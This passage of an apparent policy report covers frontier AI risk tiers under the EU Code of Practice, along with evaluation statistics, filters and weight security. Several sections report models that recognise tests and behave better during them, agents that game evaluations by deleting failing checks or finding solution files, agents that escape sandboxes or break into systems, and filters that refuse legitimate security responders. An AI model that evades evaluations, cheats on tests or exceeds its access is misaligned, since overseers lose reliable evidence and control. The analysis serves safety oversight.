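In Gipiškis and colleagues' example scales, a likelihood rating of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity rating of 1 means a mild inconvenience to the user, and a 5 means a death or financial damage of more than about $10 million. The score is the two ratings multiplied together.

The table uses an assumed cost of $10 and probability of 95% for the inconvenience, and an assumed probability of 0.5% for each larger loss. The expected loss is the actual probability multiplied by the actual cost.

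| Harm | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 inconvenience | 5 × 1 | 5 | $9.50 |
| $10 million loss | 1 × 5 | 5 | $50,000 |
| $10 billion loss | 1 × 5 | 5 | $50 million |

The first two harms have the same score, but the second has an expected loss more than 5,000 times as large. The third scores no higher because the severity scale stops at 5. A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A harm with a 95% chance and a severity of 2 would score 10, twice as much as the $10 million loss, but its expected loss would be larger only if it cost more than about $53,000.

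The ratings are open to interpretation because the scales do not specify whether to rate the harm to one user or to all of them. If a million users each face the $10 inconvenience, the total expected loss is $9.5 million.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When more severe harms are less frequent, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks from AI may well follow this pattern.

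Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for fully quantitative assessment, with probability distributions that show the uncertainty. For AI, many of those probabilities would be guesses, but a reviewer can dispute a guess of "between 0.01% and 1%" in a way they can't dispute a rating of 1. A reasonable compromise would be to sort risks with a matrix first, then estimate ranges for every risk with the highest severity, whatever its score.

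### Risk tiers and safety margins

Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each risk it defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that trigger stated measures. Tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the company may add other factors, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the company can use different criteria if tiers do not suit them.

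Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" tier for biological and chemical risks. A model reached this tier if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers could test this by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the older tools, but someone would still have to decide how big a difference counts as "meaningful".

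Stelling and colleagues describe risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining theirs, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to derive two linked thresholds from a risk tolerance. The first is for the danger, such as the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory planning tasks with the model's help. The second is for the safeguards, such as the share of attacks a filter must stop. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they cannot, the company pauses. The Code allows tiers that work this way, but it also allows tiers that describe only what the model can do and give no figure for how likely harm is. The company must still justify why its tiers keep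 the risk acceptable.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so that the analysis would cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Safety scores tend to rise with general performance, so a good score is no reason to ignore a capability tier.

The company also has to add a safety margin, meaning room for error between the measured risk and the limit. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

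- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have missed some of what it can do
- people may get round the safeguards

Gipiškis and colleagues compare this with engineering, where fasteners on critical structures often have a safety factor of four or more, meaning they can carry at least four times the expected load. If a large margin is impractical, engineers can inspect the structure more often. Suppose a model reaches the tier when it completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. A company that thinks better prompting could add 15 percentage points would treat the model as having reached the tier at 45%. The Code only requires an "appropriate" margin, so a company could choose five points if it could justify them.

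A signatory can continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that they will soon be unacceptable, it has to restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the analysis. This is firmer than many company frameworks, where Stelling and colleagues often found phrases such as "may consider" used for major decisions like pausing development. But the company also defines "acceptable", so the rule can still have little effect.

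### Forecasting the next tier

Safeguards take time to build, so Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company must do this for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section for these estimates in its template for a company framework.

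The Signatory Taskforce discussed the forecasts at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining estimates from different companies into an overall view of the industry. The Code allows companies to take such combined forecasts into account.

A combined forecast could show that one company expects to pass a tier much later than its competitors do, perhaps because a later date would let it put off spending on safeguards. But it does not replace each company's own estimate. If three companies expect to pass a tier in 6, 12 and 30 months, the average is 16 months, and planning around that average would make the first company ten months late.

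The AI Office could also compare a company's past forecasts with what happened. Under the Code, a safety margin should reflect, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose models have repeatedly exceeded risk tiers earlier than it predicted should therefore have to use a larger margin.

### Who should set the limits

The main objection is that companies set the limits for their own products. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over some of the definitions it enforces, and that companies do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that companies' biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats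 differ. Competition may also push limits upwards. Several companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues measured their risks relative to those of competitors, and standards would fall across the industry if every company accepted a little more risk because the others did.

The frameworks in that study scored between 8% and 34% overall on 65 criteria, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark was a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose. The scores therefore measure how closely companies' frameworks match one demanding ideal, and they date from before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

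Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks may discourage them from setting precise limits, because breaking a numerical limit would be easier to prove than breaking a promise to keep risk "low". California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its framework.

The usual reply is that no outside body yet knows enough to choose the numbers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gave this view some support in an accompanying statement. They wrote that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI development, and recommended increasing its AI safety unit to 100 staff. A poorly chosen number can also do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, and that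 thresholds tend to be based on what regulators can measure, even if that captures only part of the risk.

In mature sectors, companies can often look up a limit on acceptable risk. For large passenger aircraft, certification guidance puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a goal without a probability: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". But ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and leaves the levels to them, much as the Code does.

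Aircraft engineers can work with such a small number because they know how often individual parts fail and can calculate what happens when several fail together. Language models have no parts with known failure rates, and collecting enough data from their use would take too long. If nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, statisticians can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, they would need about 30,000 catastrophe-free years of use. With 50 similar models in service, that would take 600 years.

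These difficulties are a good reason not to write a precise probability into a standard now, but they don't justify leaving the whole decision to companies. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the decision to accept a risk as partly technical and partly moral. They say the moral part should not be left to a company's engineers or managers, and should involve finding out what society considers acceptable. A company may know best how often its filter fails, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what chance of a deadly epidemic other people should be exposed to.

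Outside bodies could also set some limits without knowing every probability. The AI Office could require companies to use the same definition of a novice, comparison tools and reporting format for a biological risk tier. It could then make the strictest workable limit any company has adopted the minimum standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance, which suggests that there are fewer good practices to copy in analysis.

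Martino Lena proposes a more modest step, a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without prescribing those choices. This would help outsiders compare companies, but a company could openly choose a high level of risk and still comply.

Political support for limits set from outside AI companies is growing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten regulatory gaps. Microsoft, itself an AI developer, calls in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) for governments to establish safety and robustness standards, and for a debate on whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

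### AI agents as the hard case

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make every step of this procedure harder. The Code takes them into account by requiring companies to consider the tools and software that others may foreseeably connect to a model and, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, by listing collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. But a model's developer cannot foresee every combination of tools, instructions and surroundings. A downstream provider could take an agent past a capability tier by giving it a better tool, without changing the model.

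Test results from one setting may also not hold in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent based on its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were small, but the office results would have badly misled a company that had used them to set its limits.

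Long tasks make forecasts harder too. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. If the reliability of each step rises to 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. A small improvement in the model can move an agent from well below a tier to well above it, so a safety margin based on past progress may be too small.

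Another weakness is that the Code requires the first full assessment only by the time a model goes on the market. Until then, a company may rely on light tests unless those tests or other evidence reveal a problem. The Commons committee reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, so agents can harm outsiders while a company is still testing them. For models that can act on their own, it would be safer to require a full assessment before the company first connects them to the internet or gives them access to its own computers.

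Stopping an agent after something goes wrong may not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and that restoring an earlier state does not help if the agent has already done something irreversible. The Code lists loss of control as a compulsory risk but does not specify emergency stops or other ways to control agents. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks offered research directions for loss of control instead of working safeguards. A company could therefore define a tier for loss of control without yet knowing which safeguards would make a model in that tier acceptable. The Code would then require the company to stop before its model reached that tier.

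## Model evaluation as a risk management measure

A company that has defined risk tiers relies mainly on model evaluation to determine which tier its model has reached. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or stop, so a flawed test can lead to a wrong decision.

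### Four ways to test a model

Evaluators distinguish four kinds of work. Capability elicitation is usually a part of the other three and not a test of its own.

| Method | What evaluators do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the answers, often automatically | How models compare on the same tasks | Abilities that the tasks leave out |
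| Red teaming | Attack the model to find weaknesses | That a particular weakness exists | That no others remain |
| Capability elicitation | Improve the prompts, tools, computing time or training until the model does as well as they can make it do | The least that the model is capable of | The most that a more skilled person could get from it |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who have, say, only a search engine | Whether the model helps people with a task | How much it would help a determined attacker with more time |

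An uplift study comes closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but it needs many participants. Suppose 14 of 50 novices succeed in planning a laboratory task with a model's help, and 10 of another 50 succeed with a search engine. The success rates are 28% and 20%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +25 percentage points. The model may therefore provide no help, or it may more than double the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points, researchers would need roughly 450 people in each group. A company that reported "no significant uplift" after the smaller study would be correct, but its result would not rule out a large uplift.

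### What the Code requires

Measure 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk. Its examples include benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Signatories choose among these methods, but some of the testing must be open-ended, meaning that evaluators also look for unexpected behaviour.

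Appendix 3 also requires tests to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible by other researchers. Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test itself. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data all help with this. External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios would. They must also test the model in the way people are likely to use it. If the developer in the medical example knows that health firms will connect its model to a library of guidelines, it should test the model with a similar library. If the decision to release a model depends on safeguards, evaluators must attack those too.

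The Code is unusually specific about resources for evaluation. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which a member might show with a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work. Teams get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for evaluation for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators are entitled to adequate resources on the same basis.

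| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | They suit the risk and include open-ended testing | Which benchmarks, tasks and attacks to use |
| Rigour | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How large a sample is enough |
| Elicitation | Effort matches likely attackers and expected use | Which attackers to plan for, and when to stop trying |
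| Resources | Qualified staff, access, time and computing power | How much is "adequate" |
| Result | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | The pass mark |

The evaluations must also be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, whereas the Commission's request for AI standards requires only accepted good practice. A signatory may therefore have to use a new elicitation method that a harmonised standard could not yet require. If such a standard replaced the Code, the required level of testing could fall unless the standard's writers addressed this difference.

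### NIST's outline and its guidance on benchmarks

In the United States, NIST is preparing a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025) treats evaluation as the umbrella term. Testing is an evaluation method that measures a defined characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks it against the needs of a particular use.

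The distinction between verification and validation matters for general-purpose models. In the medical example, the developer can verify that its model refuses a specified list of dangerous requests, but only the health firm and the clinics can validate the model for their patients. No developer could meet a standard that required it to validate its model for every use.

NIST does not plan to prescribe particular methods in this testing standard because they are changing too fast. NIST also cautions that nobody can generally prove mathematically how a large model will behave, and that many findings will be probabilities that go out of date. It will offer the finished draft to the US committee that feeds into SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, and after that it will have no more say than an ordinary contributor. As of August 2026, NIST still listed the standard as an outline.

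NIST's guidance on benchmarks is further along. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the draft AI 800-2, which gives voluntary practices for setting objectives, choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

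Nine countries and the EU have since built on the draft. In its guidance for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends dividing a benchmark's tasks into three sets. Evaluators use a handful of tasks to explore the model's behaviour, about 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. If they tuned and scored on the same tasks, they might find prompts that happen to work on those tasks and report too high a score.

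The split makes the final score less precise because fewer tasks count towards it. If an evaluator with 200 tasks kept 50 for the final score and the model solved 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences that companies might want to measure. The Network therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

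A more recent NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), leaves even more to the user. It describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. This suits a hospital choosing a chatbot, but two developers could both follow the method and produce results that cannot be compared.

### Missing tests and pass marks

The gap in the standards is large for robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing when conditions change. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reviewed the current and planned standards for European use and found that they deal almost exclusively with neural networks as a uniform group. In their assessment, this leaves general-purpose models largely uncovered, and providers still have to choose the tests, metrics and thresholds themselves.

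Robustness means little unless we specify what should stay stable and under which changes. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested a kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack. For tuberculosis, they trained a system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both tests suited their purpose, and neither could have replaced the other.

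Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with more specific ones for each domain, plus a repository of tests that experts keep up to date. This would help the health firm with its chatbot more than it would help the model's developer, because a general-purpose model has no single domain. The developer could at least test the model under the conditions of its most common uses.

Other researchers have proposed specific numbers. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a system the lowest safety rating if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other results. This rule stops a good average from hiding a serious failure. But 20% is a very lenient limit for an agent that can make payments or delete files, and Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in real deployments.

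### What a clean result allows

Even with an agreed pass mark, evaluators have to draw conclusions from a limited number of trials. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003

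This is the source of the 3/*n* rule in the discussion of risk limits above. The true rate may be far lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out any rate below 0.3%, which is a wide range for a popular model.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
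| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If evaluators write 20 versions of each of 50 requests, they have 1,000 prompts, but the model may respond the same way to every version of a request. They would then have only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 6%.

The problem is more serious when real use differs from the test. Suppose 1% of real requests use a trick unknown to the evaluators, and it works half the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 5 million failures in a billion requests, which is more than the bound allows. The model could still pass the test every time, because the test does not contain the trick. Running a million more trials of the same kind would make the bound smaller and even more misleading.

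Attackers also choose their requests and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, a program that made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For misuse, the success rate of a persistent attacker is therefore more informative than the average over all users.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in the model's training data. Searching for exact copies catches only some cases. Gipiškis and colleagues describe contamination through translated questions, instructions given to the people who label a dataset, and users who paste benchmark questions into a model that is later trained on their chats.

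Suppose a model could answer half of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has already seen 39% of them and answers all of those correctly. It would score about 70% instead of 50%. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark result once measured contamination reached 0.40, so if that figure referred to the share of leaked questions, they would keep this score.

A model that was trained on a test's questions may get an inflated score. In a test of dangerous abilities, this leads to unnecessary caution, but in a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, it can hide a real danger, because the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test. Test designers can keep their questions private to prevent this, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good.

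### Abilities that tests miss

Tests of dangerous abilities more often underestimate what a model can do. A model may refuse a task that it could do, or do it badly because the prompt was unclear or it lacked a tool. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have reported about elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) with what Appendix 3.2 of the Code asks for. The reported techniques include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyberattack tests, and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The comparison covers only what companies disclose, which may be less than they did.

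Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the pass@5 score is 67%, since 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67. The right figure is 67% for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, for example because the stolen password opens the account, but 20% is closer for an attacker who cannot tell. A company could place the same model above or below a 50% threshold by choosing between the two scores.

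Weak elicitation can also reduce later scrutiny. Under the Code, a company can skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one whose risks it has already accepted. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Weak elicitation can lower the new model's scores and make this condition easier to meet, although the Code also requires a safety margin for measurement errors.

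### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Some models behave differently when the input suggests that they are being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any output in which a model mentions that it is being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this.

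A test could be unreliable even if the model only sometimes recognises that it is being tested. For example, a model that fails on 1% of requests in real use, but recognises a test 90% of the time and never fails when it does, would have a failure rate of 0.1% in the test. It would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 if it never recognised tests.

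Models can also get a high score without doing the task. The Network's examples include looking up the answers online, removing the checks that a program is failing, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* also covers cheating by AI agents. Evaluators can cut off internet access and read the records of what the model did. If there are too many records to read, they can have another model search them, provided that people check a sample of its findings.

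### Accurate but unreliable

A test without these faults can still measure too little. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The researchers gave AI agents each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally.

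An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts at a task will succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The average also doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks, which a company could block, or on different ones each time. The study used few benchmarks and describes its findings as preliminary. It also found that some apparent unreliability came from wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks from a customer service benchmark improved almost all the scores for how well agents predicted their own failures.

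NIST analysed the results of 22 AI models on three common benchmarks and found that a type of regression model often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But no statistical method can correct for a danger that a benchmark does not cover.

### Does passing mean that a model is safe to release?

The argument that a model is safe to release because it passed its evaluations depends on five premises:

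1. The tests cover the abilities and behaviours that could cause serious harm.
2. The evaluators got as much out of the model as a likely attacker could.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the tests.
4. A score on the right side of the pass mark means that the risk is acceptable.
5. Nothing that affects the risk changes after the tests.

Evaluations cannot cover everything a model can do, because researchers have no systematic way to work out its abilities from its weights, and some abilities are too expensive to test. Defenders of evaluation can reply that a warning system does not need to be complete. If a company repeats its tests after each large increase in data or computing power, it can notice many new abilities before the public has access to them.

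Attackers have an advantage in elicitation too, since they can keep trying for years after a 20-day evaluation ends. But a test result shows the least that a model can do. If a few weeks of effort are enough to reach a dangerous tier, the company can act without knowing what a better attacker could achieve.

The early-warning reply is weakest for the premise that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Random test errors sometimes hide a danger and sometimes exaggerate it, but a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them always makes the danger look smaller than it is. Such a model could fail to trigger the warning when a company most needs it. Monitoring can catch some of these cases, but only after release.

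The pass mark for an evaluation is a score on a set of tasks, not a probability of harm, and in most cases the developer chose it. Setting the mark in advance is still useful because it makes a bad result harder for the developer to explain away. When the developer updates the model or a customer gives it a new tool, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. Benchmarks are cheap enough to repeat after such changes, although the customer may have to run them.

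These replies justify testing, but the original argument still fails. A failed evaluation, once evaluators have ruled out contamination and cheating, is a strong reason to stop or add safeguards, while a pass is a much weaker reason to go ahead. A standard could therefore attach duties directly to bad results and require further evidence, such as tested safeguards and a monitoring plan, before a release.

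It would also have to prevent companies from training their models for the test. A NIST draft on AI evaluation discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. One remedy is for a public body to keep the test questions from developers. NIST has started a voluntary programme that gives models blind data, which developers are not supposed to use for training, according to Defense One (2026). The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A comparable test for the Code's four compulsory risks would still need its own questions, and people with the expertise and security to keep them secret.

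## Safeguards, security, staged release and incident reporting

A model that reaches a dangerous tier in its evaluations may still be acceptable if it has enough safeguards against the harm. A company can apply these safeguards to the training data, the finished model, its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, or who is allowed to use it. If the safeguards fail, the company has to detect the failure and report it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and few of the reporting rules then in force applied to the incident.

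### Barriers around a model

| Barrier | Example for the medical chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer removes texts on making pathogens more dangerous | The model can still use such texts if someone supplies them |
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines to help plan a poisoning | It may also refuse a toxicologist, and later training can weaken the refusals |
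| Filtering inputs and outputs | A second model reads each exchange and stops dangerous ones | Harmless and harmful requests can look alike |
| Limiting access | The chatbot can read guidelines but cannot change prescriptions | One overlooked connection may be enough to get round the limit |
| Staged or controlled release | Ten clinics use the chatbot before a thousand do | A small group may never meet a rare fault |

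Data filtering and refusal training change the model itself, so their effects remain in every copy until someone retrains it. The other safeguards work only while the organisation running the model keeps them in place.

Commitment 5 of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life. It gives eight examples, none of them compulsory. They include all the barriers in the table except limits on tools, as well as tools that help downstream companies reduce risk and ways for AI agents to identify themselves to each other.

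The commitment's firmest requirement is that safeguards be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. A company that sells access through an API must plan for users who keep trying to get around the safeguards, and one that publishes the weights must also plan for people who retrain the model. Signatories must tell the AI Office about each safeguard's limitations and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its most capable. The AI Office can then see how much of the company's case depends on the safeguards.

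### How well filters work, and whom they block

Anthropic has published detailed tests of filters on its own models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to recognise requests and answers about weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a single method that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

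The researchers then tested a more lenient version on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. In a public trial in February 2025, however, four of 339 participants got past the classifiers on all eight questions, which suggests that results on computer-generated attacks were a poor guide to what determined people could do.

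*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. These are good results, although the company that ran the studies also sells the models, and the tests covered a narrow set of subjects. A filter for weapons questions may not work as well for cyberattacks, where the same command can serve an attacker or a defender.

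Even when a filter refuses few requests, most of those it refuses can be harmless. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous and a filter catches nine of them. If it refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 500, of which 491 (98%) are harmless. Those refusals may be justified if they prevent a weapons attack, but they mostly affect people whose ordinary work resembles dangerous activity.

Security staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder in the July break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they first tried blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. An average refusal rate would hide such a failure, so standards should call for separate refusal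 rates for legitimate specialists, such as security staff and virologists.

One remedy is controlled access, in which a company checks who a customer is and then relaxes some filters. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity after the incident. But there may be no time to apply during an emergency, so organisations likely to need such access should arrange it beforehand.

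### Protecting the weights

Filters around a model offer no protection once a thief copies its weights and runs them elsewhere. Commitment 6 of the Code therefore requires signatories to protect models and the computers that hold them against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each signatory writes a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the signatory expects.

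The Code defines the outside attackers as having roughly the ability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, a budget of up to €1 million for the operation, and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. This describes a capable criminal group. An intelligence service could spend far more, and the Code does not explicitly require every company to plan for one.

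The required measures include ordinary physical security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists restricted access to data centres, inspections for unauthorised people or devices, background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights, and training in recognising insider threats. A company that departs from a listed measure has to achieve the same objective another way.

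The Code counts AI models as possible insider threats. A model might, for example, copy its own weights out of secure storage, so companies also have to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A model under test is already on the company's machines, while much of ordinary computer security is designed to stop attackers who start outside the network.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. But one model can be worse than another overall and better at something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. The AI Office could prevent misuse of the exemption by asking companies to compare models separately for each systemic risk.

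### Staged release

The Code suggests starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. A staged release is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a new model. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once during the trial, since 1 − 0.99999<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 0.63. If it occurs once in a million, the chance is about 10%. Vetted users are also less likely than the public to attempt serious misuse, so a trial without incidents is little evidence of how the model would hold up against attackers.

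Before a staged release, a company should decide what it needs to learn at each stage, how many conversations that will take and which results would stop the rollout. Otherwise, it could call any slow launch a staged release.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't see what they do with it or check who they are. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it can warn people and stop offering the file, but it can't recall existing copies. Commitment 6 ends for a model when its weights become public because there is no longer a secret to protect.

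The case for openness is nevertheless strong. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and a supplier cannot withdraw it or raise its price. After the commercial filters blocked its staff, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

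In this case the attacking models were closed and the defender's was open, which counts against the view that openness is the main danger. But OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards for a test, whereas an attacker can run an open model without safeguards at any time. It is useful to compare how much a new open model would help attackers and defenders, given the models that both can already use.

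Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive later training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. When they tried to teach these models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after the main training could resist. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

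This kind of filtering does not make the model refuse anything, so it causes no wrongful refusals in the usual sense, but it leaves the model without knowledge that could matter to a vaccine researcher. Another important gap is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. The models were also small compared with the leading ones, which may be able to infer more of the missing knowledge.

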